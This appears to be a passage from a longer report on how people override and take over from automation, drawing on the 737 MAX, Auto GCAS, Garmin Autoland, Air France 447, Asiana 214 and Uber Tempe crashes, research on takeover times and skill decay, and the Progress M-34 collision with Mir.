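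The procedure that Boeing relied on ends with the pilots flipping two cutout switches on the centre console. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had used them on the same aircraft and completed their flight. On earlier 737s, one switch disabled the automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch cut power to the motor that both systems used. Pilots who used the switches to stop MCAS therefore lost the quickest way to undo its changes, and had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel beside their knees.

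The Ethiopian crew tried this. Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the Lion Air crash, and the crew moved the switches to cutout within about two minutes of takeoff. But they had left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying faster than its limit of 340 knots. Air pressing on the misplaced stabiliser put a heavy load on the screw that the wheel turns, and the crew's pull on the elevators added to it. Aerodynamic loads grow with the square of speed, so at 340 knots they are about 85% higher than at 250. Older manuals described relieving the load by letting the nose drop for a few seconds while turning the wheel, but that takes height, and this aircraft was low. The first officer reported that the wheel wasn't working. The flight data suggest that the crew then restored the electric trim. They made two brief nose-up inputs, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft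 dived.

Slower flying would have made the wheel easier to turn, so the crew's handling contributed to the accident. But while the stabiliser was moving, the crew also had to deal with a stall warning and disagreeing speed and altitude displays, all caused by the failed vane's bad reading. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without including the other effects of a failed vane. Congressional investigators later found Boeing records that described a response slower than 10 seconds as potentially catastrophic.

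The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both vanes and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the column alone. The manuals describe it, and pilots practise in a simulator. These changes deal with the causes of both crashes more directly than training alone would have.

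### Taking a fighter from its pilot

Sometimes the pilot is the one who fails. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness when a turn of more than 8 g drained the blood from his brain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force, the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground. It then rolled itself upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off.

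The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a fighter jet's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and pulls the jet up if it is about to hit the ground. It hands control back once the aircraft is safe. Its designers gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would be useless in combat. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, when a pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already.

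Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it is older. Some of these pilots might have recovered anyway. The student who lost consciousness in 2016 woke during the automatic pull-up and added to it, according to Lockheed Martin. But with four seconds left, he would almost certainly have woken too late without the system. In tests the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, which by the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions.

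The pilot can still override it, but only in limited ways. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said in remarks reproduced by NLR that his team had found full pilot authority dangerous because a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, and could cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

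This arrangement suits a disoriented pilot, who may feel upright while banked steeply and try to undo the computer's correct roll. The pilot must deliberately press the paddle to cancel the roll, so moving the stick sideways in confusion has no effect. The arrangement would not stop a pilot who meant to crash, as the Germanwings co-pilot did, because he could press the paddle.

### The first emergency Autoland

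Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over completely when the pilot of a small aircraft is incapacitated. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency, and the pilots were conscious at the time.

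On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The loss of pressure triggered an automatic emergency descent and then Autoland, which landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

The pilots could have cancelled Autoland, but they left it engaged and watched it, ready to fly the aircraft themselves. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator's reasons. The pilots were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The system was also "binary (all-or-nothing)", so they could not keep its navigation while taking back other tasks.

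Garmin had not designed it for pilots in their position. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that the safety case assumed the pilots could do nothing, and that regulators accepted lower reliability than they require of airliner landing systems. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said how far the standards were relaxed, but suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency system would crash one time in ten. It would still save nine in ten people whose only pilot had collapsed. For a healthy crew who would otherwise crash one time in a thousand, it would be worthwhile only if they could rescue at least 99% of its failed landings. These pilots' own odds were worse than usual, so their choice was reasonable, but one good landing is little evidence that the next crew should do the same.

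They were also supervising a system whose limits they may not have known. Autoland can't abandon a landing and try again, a limit the King Air's flight manual supplement doesn't mention. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that the system doesn't look for other traffic, check whether a runway is closed or follow controllers' instructions. Controllers in Colorado kept other aircraft away, but at an airport without a control tower, a crew monitoring Autoland would have to watch for traffic and vehicles on the runway themselves.

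### Rules for designers

Software that can overrule a pilot needs sensors that won't all fail for the same reason. MCAS used only one. Lufthansa's A321 had three of the same kind, and cold disabled two together. Sensor faults can also keep software from acting when it should, as on an XL Airways A320 near Perpignan in 2008. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water left in two of its vanes after a rinse froze in flight. When the crew later slowed down at low altitude to check the stall protection, it didn't act. The aircraft stalled, and all seven people aboard died. Calculating the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed, weight and motion is a better remedy for either Airbus fault than adding a fourth vane, because ice on the vanes doesn't affect the calculation. European regulators pressed Boeing to develop a source of this kind for the MAX.

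The pilot should be able to disconnect the automation with one action, preferably the one that comes naturally under stress. Pilots who dislike what an autopilot is doing often grab the controls. In 1994 the crew of a China Airlines A300-600 pushed against an engaged autopilot that was trimming the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* describes a milder case from 1996, in which the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 pulled back before disconnecting the autopilot. When he disconnected it, the aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g and four people in the cabin were hurt. Accidents like these led the FAA to tighten its rule on airliner autopilots. MCAS was outside the autopilot, so the quick-disconnect button didn't stop it.

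Disconnecting one function should leave the others working. The MAX's cutout switches disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. The redesign kept that arrangement but made the loss less dangerous by limiting how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Autoland had a smaller version of the same fault. One of the King Air's pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and changing frequency would have meant cancelling the landing. Designers can check for this fault by listing everything each switch disables and asking whether the pilot will need any of it in the next minute.

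People also need to see who or what has control, and what it is doing. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* recounts a 1991 incident in which an airliner at 31,000 feet rolled so slowly that its crew may have felt nothing. They noticed the steep bank only when they checked their instruments after a warning light, and lost nearly 10,000 feet recovering. An autopilot can also hide a growing problem by correcting for it. As ice builds up on the wings, the autopilot uses more and more of its available control, then disconnects and leaves the pilots with an aircraft out of trim and close to a stall. The FAA therefore wanted an earlier alert where the system can detect the problem, though it accepted that some failures require an immediate disconnection.

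The information sent to people outside the aircraft has to be accurate too. Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" while two conscious pilots sat at the controls, and the tower controller told other traffic that the King Air had no radio. If the pilots had taken over on the final approach, the controller would still have expected the aircraft to stop on the runway with nobody able to move it. A message that the automation was flying and the crew's condition was unknown would have been accurate whether or not the pilots were incapacitated.

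## Taking over in time

A person with good controls and full authority to use them can still take over too late. Much of the delay comes before they act, while they work out that something is wrong and what the automation is doing. Accident reports describe how pilots lose this time, and experiments have measured the delay in drivers.

### How automation surprises people

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The standard account is *Automation Surprises* (1997), a handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. They argued that surprises come more from a poor fit between the design and the operator's understanding of it than from carelessness.

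Much of the trouble involves modes. The same input can have different effects in different modes, so a pilot who is mistaken about the mode can make an input that seems correct but is dangerous. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the normal rate, and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The same knob set either the angle or the rate, depending on which mode the pilots had chosen with a separate button.

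Automation can also change mode without a direct command. An autopilot climbing to a selected altitude switches by itself to holding that altitude, and a pilot's action on one system may change the mode of another. The cockpit often displays the change only as a few new letters on a screen, and a pilot who didn't ask for the change has little reason to look for them.

Surprises of this kind are common and usually harmless. The best figures come from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts used it to estimate that each pilot has about three a year, or about one per 110 flights at the sample's median of 28 flights a month. De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) covers the 180 pilots who described a recent case. About 90% of these events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it.

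Of the pilots who answered a question about how the surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves. An alert had warned 7%, and a colleague had pointed it out to 5%. Pilots can't report a surprise that nobody noticed, so the 89% figure is less reassuring than it looks.

De Boer and Dekker used the answers to compare two explanations. One is that people trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that they misunderstand how it works and interpret what they see to fit that misunderstanding, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker favour the second explanation, partly because 59% of the pilots trusted the automation as much after the event as before.

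The survey is better evidence of how often pilots are surprised than of why, and its evidence on causes is weaker than the authors suggest. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events. The authors interpret this as misunderstanding, because certified equipment rarely malfunctions, but the pilots didn't say they had misunderstood anything. The authors also report too much trust as a cause in 12% of cases, but this appears to be its share of all 315 causes that the pilots named. As a share of the 180 events it is 21%, about the same as lack of system knowledge, at 19%.

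### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an A330 with 228 people aboard, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain went to rest at about 02:02, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The timeline below is from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

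| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The automatic throttle also disconnects, and the flight controls drop to alternate law, which doesn't prevent a stall | The co-pilot on the right takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly | The other co-pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 0:11 | The nose is rising toward 11 degrees, and the aircraft starts a climb that reaches 7,000 feet per minute | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
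| 0:31 | The left speed display is correct again | The other co-pilot has asked for a descent, and the flying pilot has lowered the nose, but not enough |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 1:37 | The aircraft has peaked at 38,000 feet and is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns |
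| 2:12 | The stall warning, which had stopped, starts again | The flying pilot has begun to push the nose down |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard | |

The co-pilot's takeover time was excellent because he took the controls almost at once, but he never regained stable control. In alternate law, an A330 stays nearly level if the pilot makes no pitch input, so he needed only to add some thrust and make small corrections to keep the wings level. Neither pilot called for Air France's unreliable airspeed procedure.

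The blocked probes had also made his altitude display drop by about 330 feet. BEA thinks that he may have been trying to climb back and that the shock of the alarm made his movements too large. It could not establish why he kept the nose up after that.

The check that triggered alternate law was designed to detect several blocked probes. But the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle and the protections, and no message identified the airspeed as the problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. This may have made the pilots fear they were flying too fast, and pulling the nose up is a natural response to that fear.

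The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose, also misled the pilots. The bars vanished when the speed readings failed and then came back by themselves. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode, and the flying pilot probably followed the bars.

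The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft had stalled. The software rejected the angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. Pushing the nose down made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

The other co-pilot was poorly placed to correct him. It was dark, he could not easily see his colleague's sidestick, and he was reading out a changing list of faults. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. When the captain came back, the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it, and he had not seen how it got into trouble.

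BEA judged that by about two minutes after the disconnection, only a very determined crew with a good grasp of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The crew therefore had one or two minutes to recover, and they spent much of that time trying to identify a fault that was clearing by itself. All three speed displays agreed again after about a minute.

BEA had to infer much of what the pilots believed, because they seldom said what they were trying to do. It had firmer evidence about the stall warning from earlier flights with similar faults, on which nearly all the crews who heard it thought it irrelevant. But those crews stayed close to their flight paths, so the displays can't be the whole explanation.

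Surprise and startle both slow people down. Landman (2017) describes surprise as a mismatch between new information and expectations, and startle as a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. Surprise alone can spoil a well-practised response. *The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* (2017) describes a test of twenty airline pilots who had practised recovering from stalls in predictable exercises. They had significantly more trouble following the recommended steps when a stall surprised them than when they expected it. A designer who tests takeovers only with crews who know what is coming will therefore overestimate how well crews take over when surprised.

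### Asiana 214

On Asiana Airlines flight 214, the automatic throttle stayed on but stopped controlling airspeed. The Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed. According to the NTSB, this started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude selected on the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD.

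In HOLD, the automatic throttle leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The pilot expected it to add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, as it would in other modes. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD, according to SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed. The crew tried to climb away when they were below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died, as the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) records.

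The probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, included the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" and the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed. The NTSB also blamed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The crew should have been watching their speed whatever mode they thought they were in. But HOLD was on the display throughout, so displaying a mode correctly is not enough. An alert triggered by falling speed can work even if the pilot has misunderstood the mode, if it sounds early enough. The 777's low-speed alert came too late for an aircraft so close to the ground.

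### Watching a system that rarely fails

Airline pilots have other work to do while the autopilot flies, but the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had little to do except watch. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software relied partly on machine learning, but Uber's engineers had written the rule for when the car could brake hard.

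The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

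Uber had programmed the car to suppress hard braking for one second in an emergency, in case the alarm was false. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. An earlier alert would not have helped much. When the car recognised the emergency, it had about 22 metres left and needed about 21 metres to stop at full braking. A computer could have stopped in that distance by braking immediately, but a person would have used up the spare metre before reacting.

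Uber relied on the operator to see the hazard herself. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her phone was streaming a video, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking toward where she had put it.

The operator chose to watch a video, which is different from trying to pay attention and failing, but the automation had made inattention easy to get away with. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails, which fits Bainbridge's argument about monitoring.

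Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and the braking system avoided hitting her in 17. Uber supervised its operators poorly, even though it had an inward-facing camera that could have revealed the operator's habit.

Even a driver who is looking at the road may not act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, although the experimenters had explained the car's limits. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would have rated them as attentive.

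### How long drivers take

Most research on takeovers uses driving simulators. The car gives a takeover request, usually a sound and a message asking the driver to resume control, and the experimenters time the response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average time from the request or hazard to the driver's first intervention was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, with a warning they could hear or feel, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. In ordinary driving, people may lack that recent practice because they may go months without having to take over.

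Some drivers also take much longer than average to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency, sometimes while they were only watching the road and sometimes while they were reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and the typical time was longer when drivers were reading. Many were probably taking their time because nothing was urgent, but a designer who allows only for the average would leave about half of drivers too little time.

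The same researchers and Victoria Banks then compared the simulator results with those of 12 drivers using a Tesla's Autopilot on a public motorway (*Transition to manual*, 2017). The drivers on the road generally took over faster, though the times in the two settings followed a similar pattern. The comparison supports using simulators to study what slows takeovers, but not to predict exact times on the road. It can't show how quickly the Tesla drivers would have taken over after an hour of reading, because Autopilot required them to keep watching the road.

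These times don't measure how long a driver needs to regain stable control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in a simulator study also called *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. Drivers also take longer to understand the traffic than to grab the wheel. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving*, found that most distracted drivers had switched off the automation within about 8 seconds, but most took 12 to 15 seconds to look at a mirror and the speedometer. Until they check the mirror, drivers may be steering without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

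Giving people less time makes them act sooner but often less well. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of a poor response, as it was on Air France 447. As well as takeover time, a test should record whether the person chose the right action and how long the vehicle took to settle.

### A time budget

An override can prevent harm only if the person can finish the recovery within the time to effect, which is the time before the fault does damage. A designer can check this by adding up how long each step takes.

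Suppose that a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, when its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 250 metres ahead. At that speed it would reach the obstacle in 6.9 seconds, but it needs 93 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road. This leaves 157 metres, or 4.3 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect. The times for each step below are invented but plausible for a fairly quick driver.

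| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and look up | 0.8 s | 29 m |
| Understand what is ahead | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| Decide to brake rather than swerve | 0.7 s | 25 m |
| Move a foot and build up brake pressure | 0.8 s | 29 m |
| Brake to a stop | 5.2 s | 93 m |
| Total | 9.0 s | 230 m |

The driver stops 20 metres short of the obstacle. If the driver takes one second longer to understand the situation, the car hits the obstacle at about 55 km/h. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 163 metres. The driver must then start braking within 2.4 seconds, but the driver in the table would need 3.8 seconds.

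Noticing and understanding take more than half of the time before braking. They also vary most, depending on what the driver was doing and how confusing the situation is. Boeing's four-second assumption for 737 MAX pilots failed partly because it allowed too little time for understanding. A better pedal would save a fraction of a second, whereas an earlier or clearer alarm might save two seconds. Slowing down helps more than either. At 95 km/h, the same driver on a dry road would have 7.6 seconds before having to brake, instead of 4.3.

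When the driver needs more time to take over than is available, the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, gives the driver at least ten seconds after a normal takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, the ten seconds and a stop at that rate take about 524 metres.

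A car can give that much notice of a motorway exit or known roadworks, which it can find on a map, but not of an obstacle that its sensors detect at 250 metres. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle imminent collisions itself. Takeover requests suit places where the automation is known to reach its limits. A driver may react in time to a sudden hazard, but designers should not count on it.

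A stopped car may be in danger if it is blocking a fast lane, and an airliner can't stop at all. If an airliner loses its airspeed readings in cruise, a safe state might be a steady nose angle and thrust setting. On Air France 447, software that held both for one minute would probably have given the pitot probes time to clear and the crew time to find the right procedure. Some newer airliners, including the Boeing 787, can estimate airspeed without these probes, which reduces the need for a sudden handover.

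### Displays for software without named modes

HOLD has a name because Boeing's engineers created it as a separate state. A learned controller may have no equivalent. A single trained network that turns camera images into a path may drive well in light rain and badly in heavy spray, with no change of state that the car could display.

The conventional software around the network usually has modes, such as driving, requesting a takeover and stopping. A car should display its current mode so that the driver knows who is in control, but the mode doesn't show whether the network is about to make a mistake. To help drivers anticipate mistakes, designers have tried displaying the objects the car has detected, its planned path or how uncertain it is.

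The Tempe crash shows the limits of displaying detected objects to the operator. Uber's tablet showed the route and the car's movement. If it had also shown the software's changing classifications, the operator would have had about four seconds to notice them. But she would have had to look down at a screen, when she could have seen the woman by looking at the road. It would have been better to program the car to slow down whenever its software kept changing an object's classification.

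A simple display of uncertainty may be more useful. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin and colleagues, 2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who were shown the car's level of uncertainty took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. The experimenters could make the display accurate because they controlled the simulation. A real network can assign high confidence to a wrong output, especially for inputs unlike its training examples. The experiment is good evidence that an accurate display would help drivers, but it doesn't show that engineers can build one for a learned controller.

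Verbal explanations have had mixed results. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015), 64 people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. They drove poorly when messages described only what the car was doing. They preferred messages that gave only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when told both, but found the extra information unpleasant.

A wrong explanation from the car can do harm even when the car drives well. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and Haupt, 2024), 232 people watched simulated drives. Errors in the explanations made them less willing to rely on the car and lowered their opinion of its driving, although the driving was identical. On a real road, that could lead to more needless takeovers.

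Learned systems can now write such explanations. In 2025 Nvidia described Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that produces a short written reason along with its planned path. The developers used extra training to make the reasons agree better with the car's actions, which suggests that the two do not match automatically. Even an explanation that matches the action may not reveal why the network chose that action.

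Words also take time to read. A driver who spends two seconds reading a sentence at 130 km/h travels 72 metres, nearly half the distance available before braking in the example above. Written reasons are better suited to the minutes before a planned handover, or to a review after the trip. In an emergency, the car should give a sound that means "brake" and start braking without waiting for the driver.

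## Keeping manual skill when the machine does the work

A person who takes over in time still has to know what to do next. Bainbridge warned that an expert who only monitors may become a beginner again, but she had no measurements of how quickly this happens. Later research suggests that the rate depends on the skill, so a pilot can keep some of the skills needed to take over an aircraft while losing others. These skills include moving the controls accurately, scanning the instruments, working out what has failed, and judging whether to step in.

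### What people forget without practice

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. On average, scores fell by 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the period without practice would rank at about the 23rd percentile of a newly trained group on a physical task and about the 13th on a cognitive one.

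The loss did not grow steadily with time. It was about 1.0 standard deviation after gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.3 after more than a year. The studies used different tasks for different gaps, so these figures don't form a forgetting curve, and Arthur and colleagues could not fit one to their data. Half the results came from gaps of a week or less, only three from gaps of more than a year, and 88% came from laboratories. The review is good evidence that thinking skills fade more than physical ones, but it is little help in deciding how often a pilot should practise.

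A newer review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), is more useful for that purpose. It covers 457 reports on skills with a physical component and estimates the loss month by month. People who didn't use a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when tested on accuracy, and after about 13 months when tested on speed. Someone out of practice may therefore still act quickly but make more mistakes, and a test that recorded only takeover time wouldn't detect those mistakes.

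### Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots keep flying, so their skills may fade differently from those of people who have stopped practising. Three simulator studies have tested how well they retain these skills. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, studied pilots from a mostly short-haul airline and published the main results with three colleagues in 2010. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, compared how well pilots retained hand-flying skills and the thinking skills that go with them. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared short-haul and long-haul crews.

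| Study | Pilots | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbatson | 66, from one airline | Approach in a Boeing 737-300 with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then a climb away | Pilots with more recent hand flying held their speed more steadily; total flying hours made no clear difference |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 | Routine flying with and without automation, navigation without the flight computer, and three instrument failures | Few large errors in hand flying, but many in navigation and diagnosis |
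| *Flying the Needles* | 126, chosen at random | Hand-flown approach without the flight director | Long-haul pilots were less accurate |

In Ebbatson's study, an examiner rated 78% of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but weak. None of them had failed the licence check they took just before the test. The pilots had flown an average of three longer approaches by hand in the previous month. Those who had flown more of them tended to hold their airspeed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44, so the number of approaches accounted for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness between pilots.

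Ebbatson used about 70 measures of performance, of which three or four would probably look significant by chance. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 of the 70, and career-long experience of less automated aircraft to six. This is fairly good evidence that recent practice matters, but weak evidence that earlier experience has a lasting benefit.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. During the arrival, the pilots went off course on only one of 96 hand-flown assignments. They had much more trouble navigating by radio beacons. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the flight without a significant error, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Nearly all could still tune the equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where they were and what came next.

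The experimenters also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings for those failures. The pilots almost always noticed a problem, but about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading display with the working ones. When every airspeed display was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning activated, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more triggered more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the automation is doing rather than letting their attention drift. That is plausible, but 16 pilots are too few for a precise correlation, and weaker pilots may have been more inclined to daydream.

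### Whether the pilot studies conflict

The studies seem to disagree more than they do, partly because they defined errors differently. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier experiment by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, used the stricter limit for a pilot's licence. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded it, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6.

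The captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference. *Flying the Needles* partly addresses this by including captains and first officers from both kinds of fleet. The fleet a pilot flew in predicted accuracy better than any other factor, although the long-haul pilots still flew different aircraft from the others.

Casner's pilots were volunteers, who may have been more confident than average, whereas the airline in the earlier Haslbeck experiment assigned nearly all of its pilots to take part. Ebbatson's task was also harder, with one engine shut down and a crosswind. Even Casner's results contain a sign of rustiness, because in one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots climbing away from an abandoned approach strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed 12 times out of 32. *Diminishing Skills?*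 (Gillen, 2010) reports that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence. Together, the studies suggest that hand flying becomes less precise without practice, especially in controlling speed, but that large errors remain uncommon on a routine flight.

Casner's comparison of hand skills with thinking skills has a different weakness. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but none practised navigating by beacons, so the two skills had not gone equally unused. The experimenters also had no earlier scores for these pilots, who may never have been good at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Still, thinking skills also faded faster in Arthur's review and in a 1971 experiment on pilots who had not flown for four months, so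 there is stronger evidence that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills than there is for how quickly either fades.

None of the three main studies tested whether pilots knew when to take over, because the experimenters decided when the automation would be unavailable. There is therefore little evidence about how pilots' judgement about when to override fades.

### Progress M-34

On 25 June 1997, the uncrewed cargo ship Progress M-34 hit the Russian space station Mir during a test in which Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering the ship by remote control. He had last trained on the simulator about four months earlier, just before his launch, and Mir had no simulator to practise on. Skill decay may have contributed to the collision, but the test also had other serious problems.

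Progress ships normally docked automatically using Kurs, a conventional radio-based system. Kurs came from Ukraine and, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, had become too expensive for Russia. The Russians wanted to replace it with TORU, which let a cosmonaut aboard the station steer the ship with hand controllers while watching a picture from a camera on the Progress.

Tsibliyev had already tried this in March with another Progress. The picture failed, and the ship passed within a few hundred metres of the station. Engineers suspected interference from the Kurs radar, so they had it switched off for the June test. This also removed the readings of distance and closing speed.

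The Progress approached from above, so its camera showed Mir against the Earth. Tsibliyev said the station was hard to make out and looked much like the clouds below it, according to NASA's *Progress Collision*. He had to judge distance mainly from the station's size on his screen, which is a poor guide to speed from far away. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the target's image grows by only about 0.3% each second at 1,000 metres. At 100 metres, it grows by about 3% each second, but the ship is then little more than half a minute from impact.

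The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, and the American astronaut Michael Foale looked for the ship through Mir's windows, but it was already close when Lazutkin saw it. Tsibliyev braked too late. The Progress struck a solar panel and then the Spektr module, which began to leak. Lazutkin and Foale disconnected the cables running through the hatch and sealed off the module. They saved the station, but losing the power from Spektr's panels left Mir with about half its supply, according to SpaceNews.

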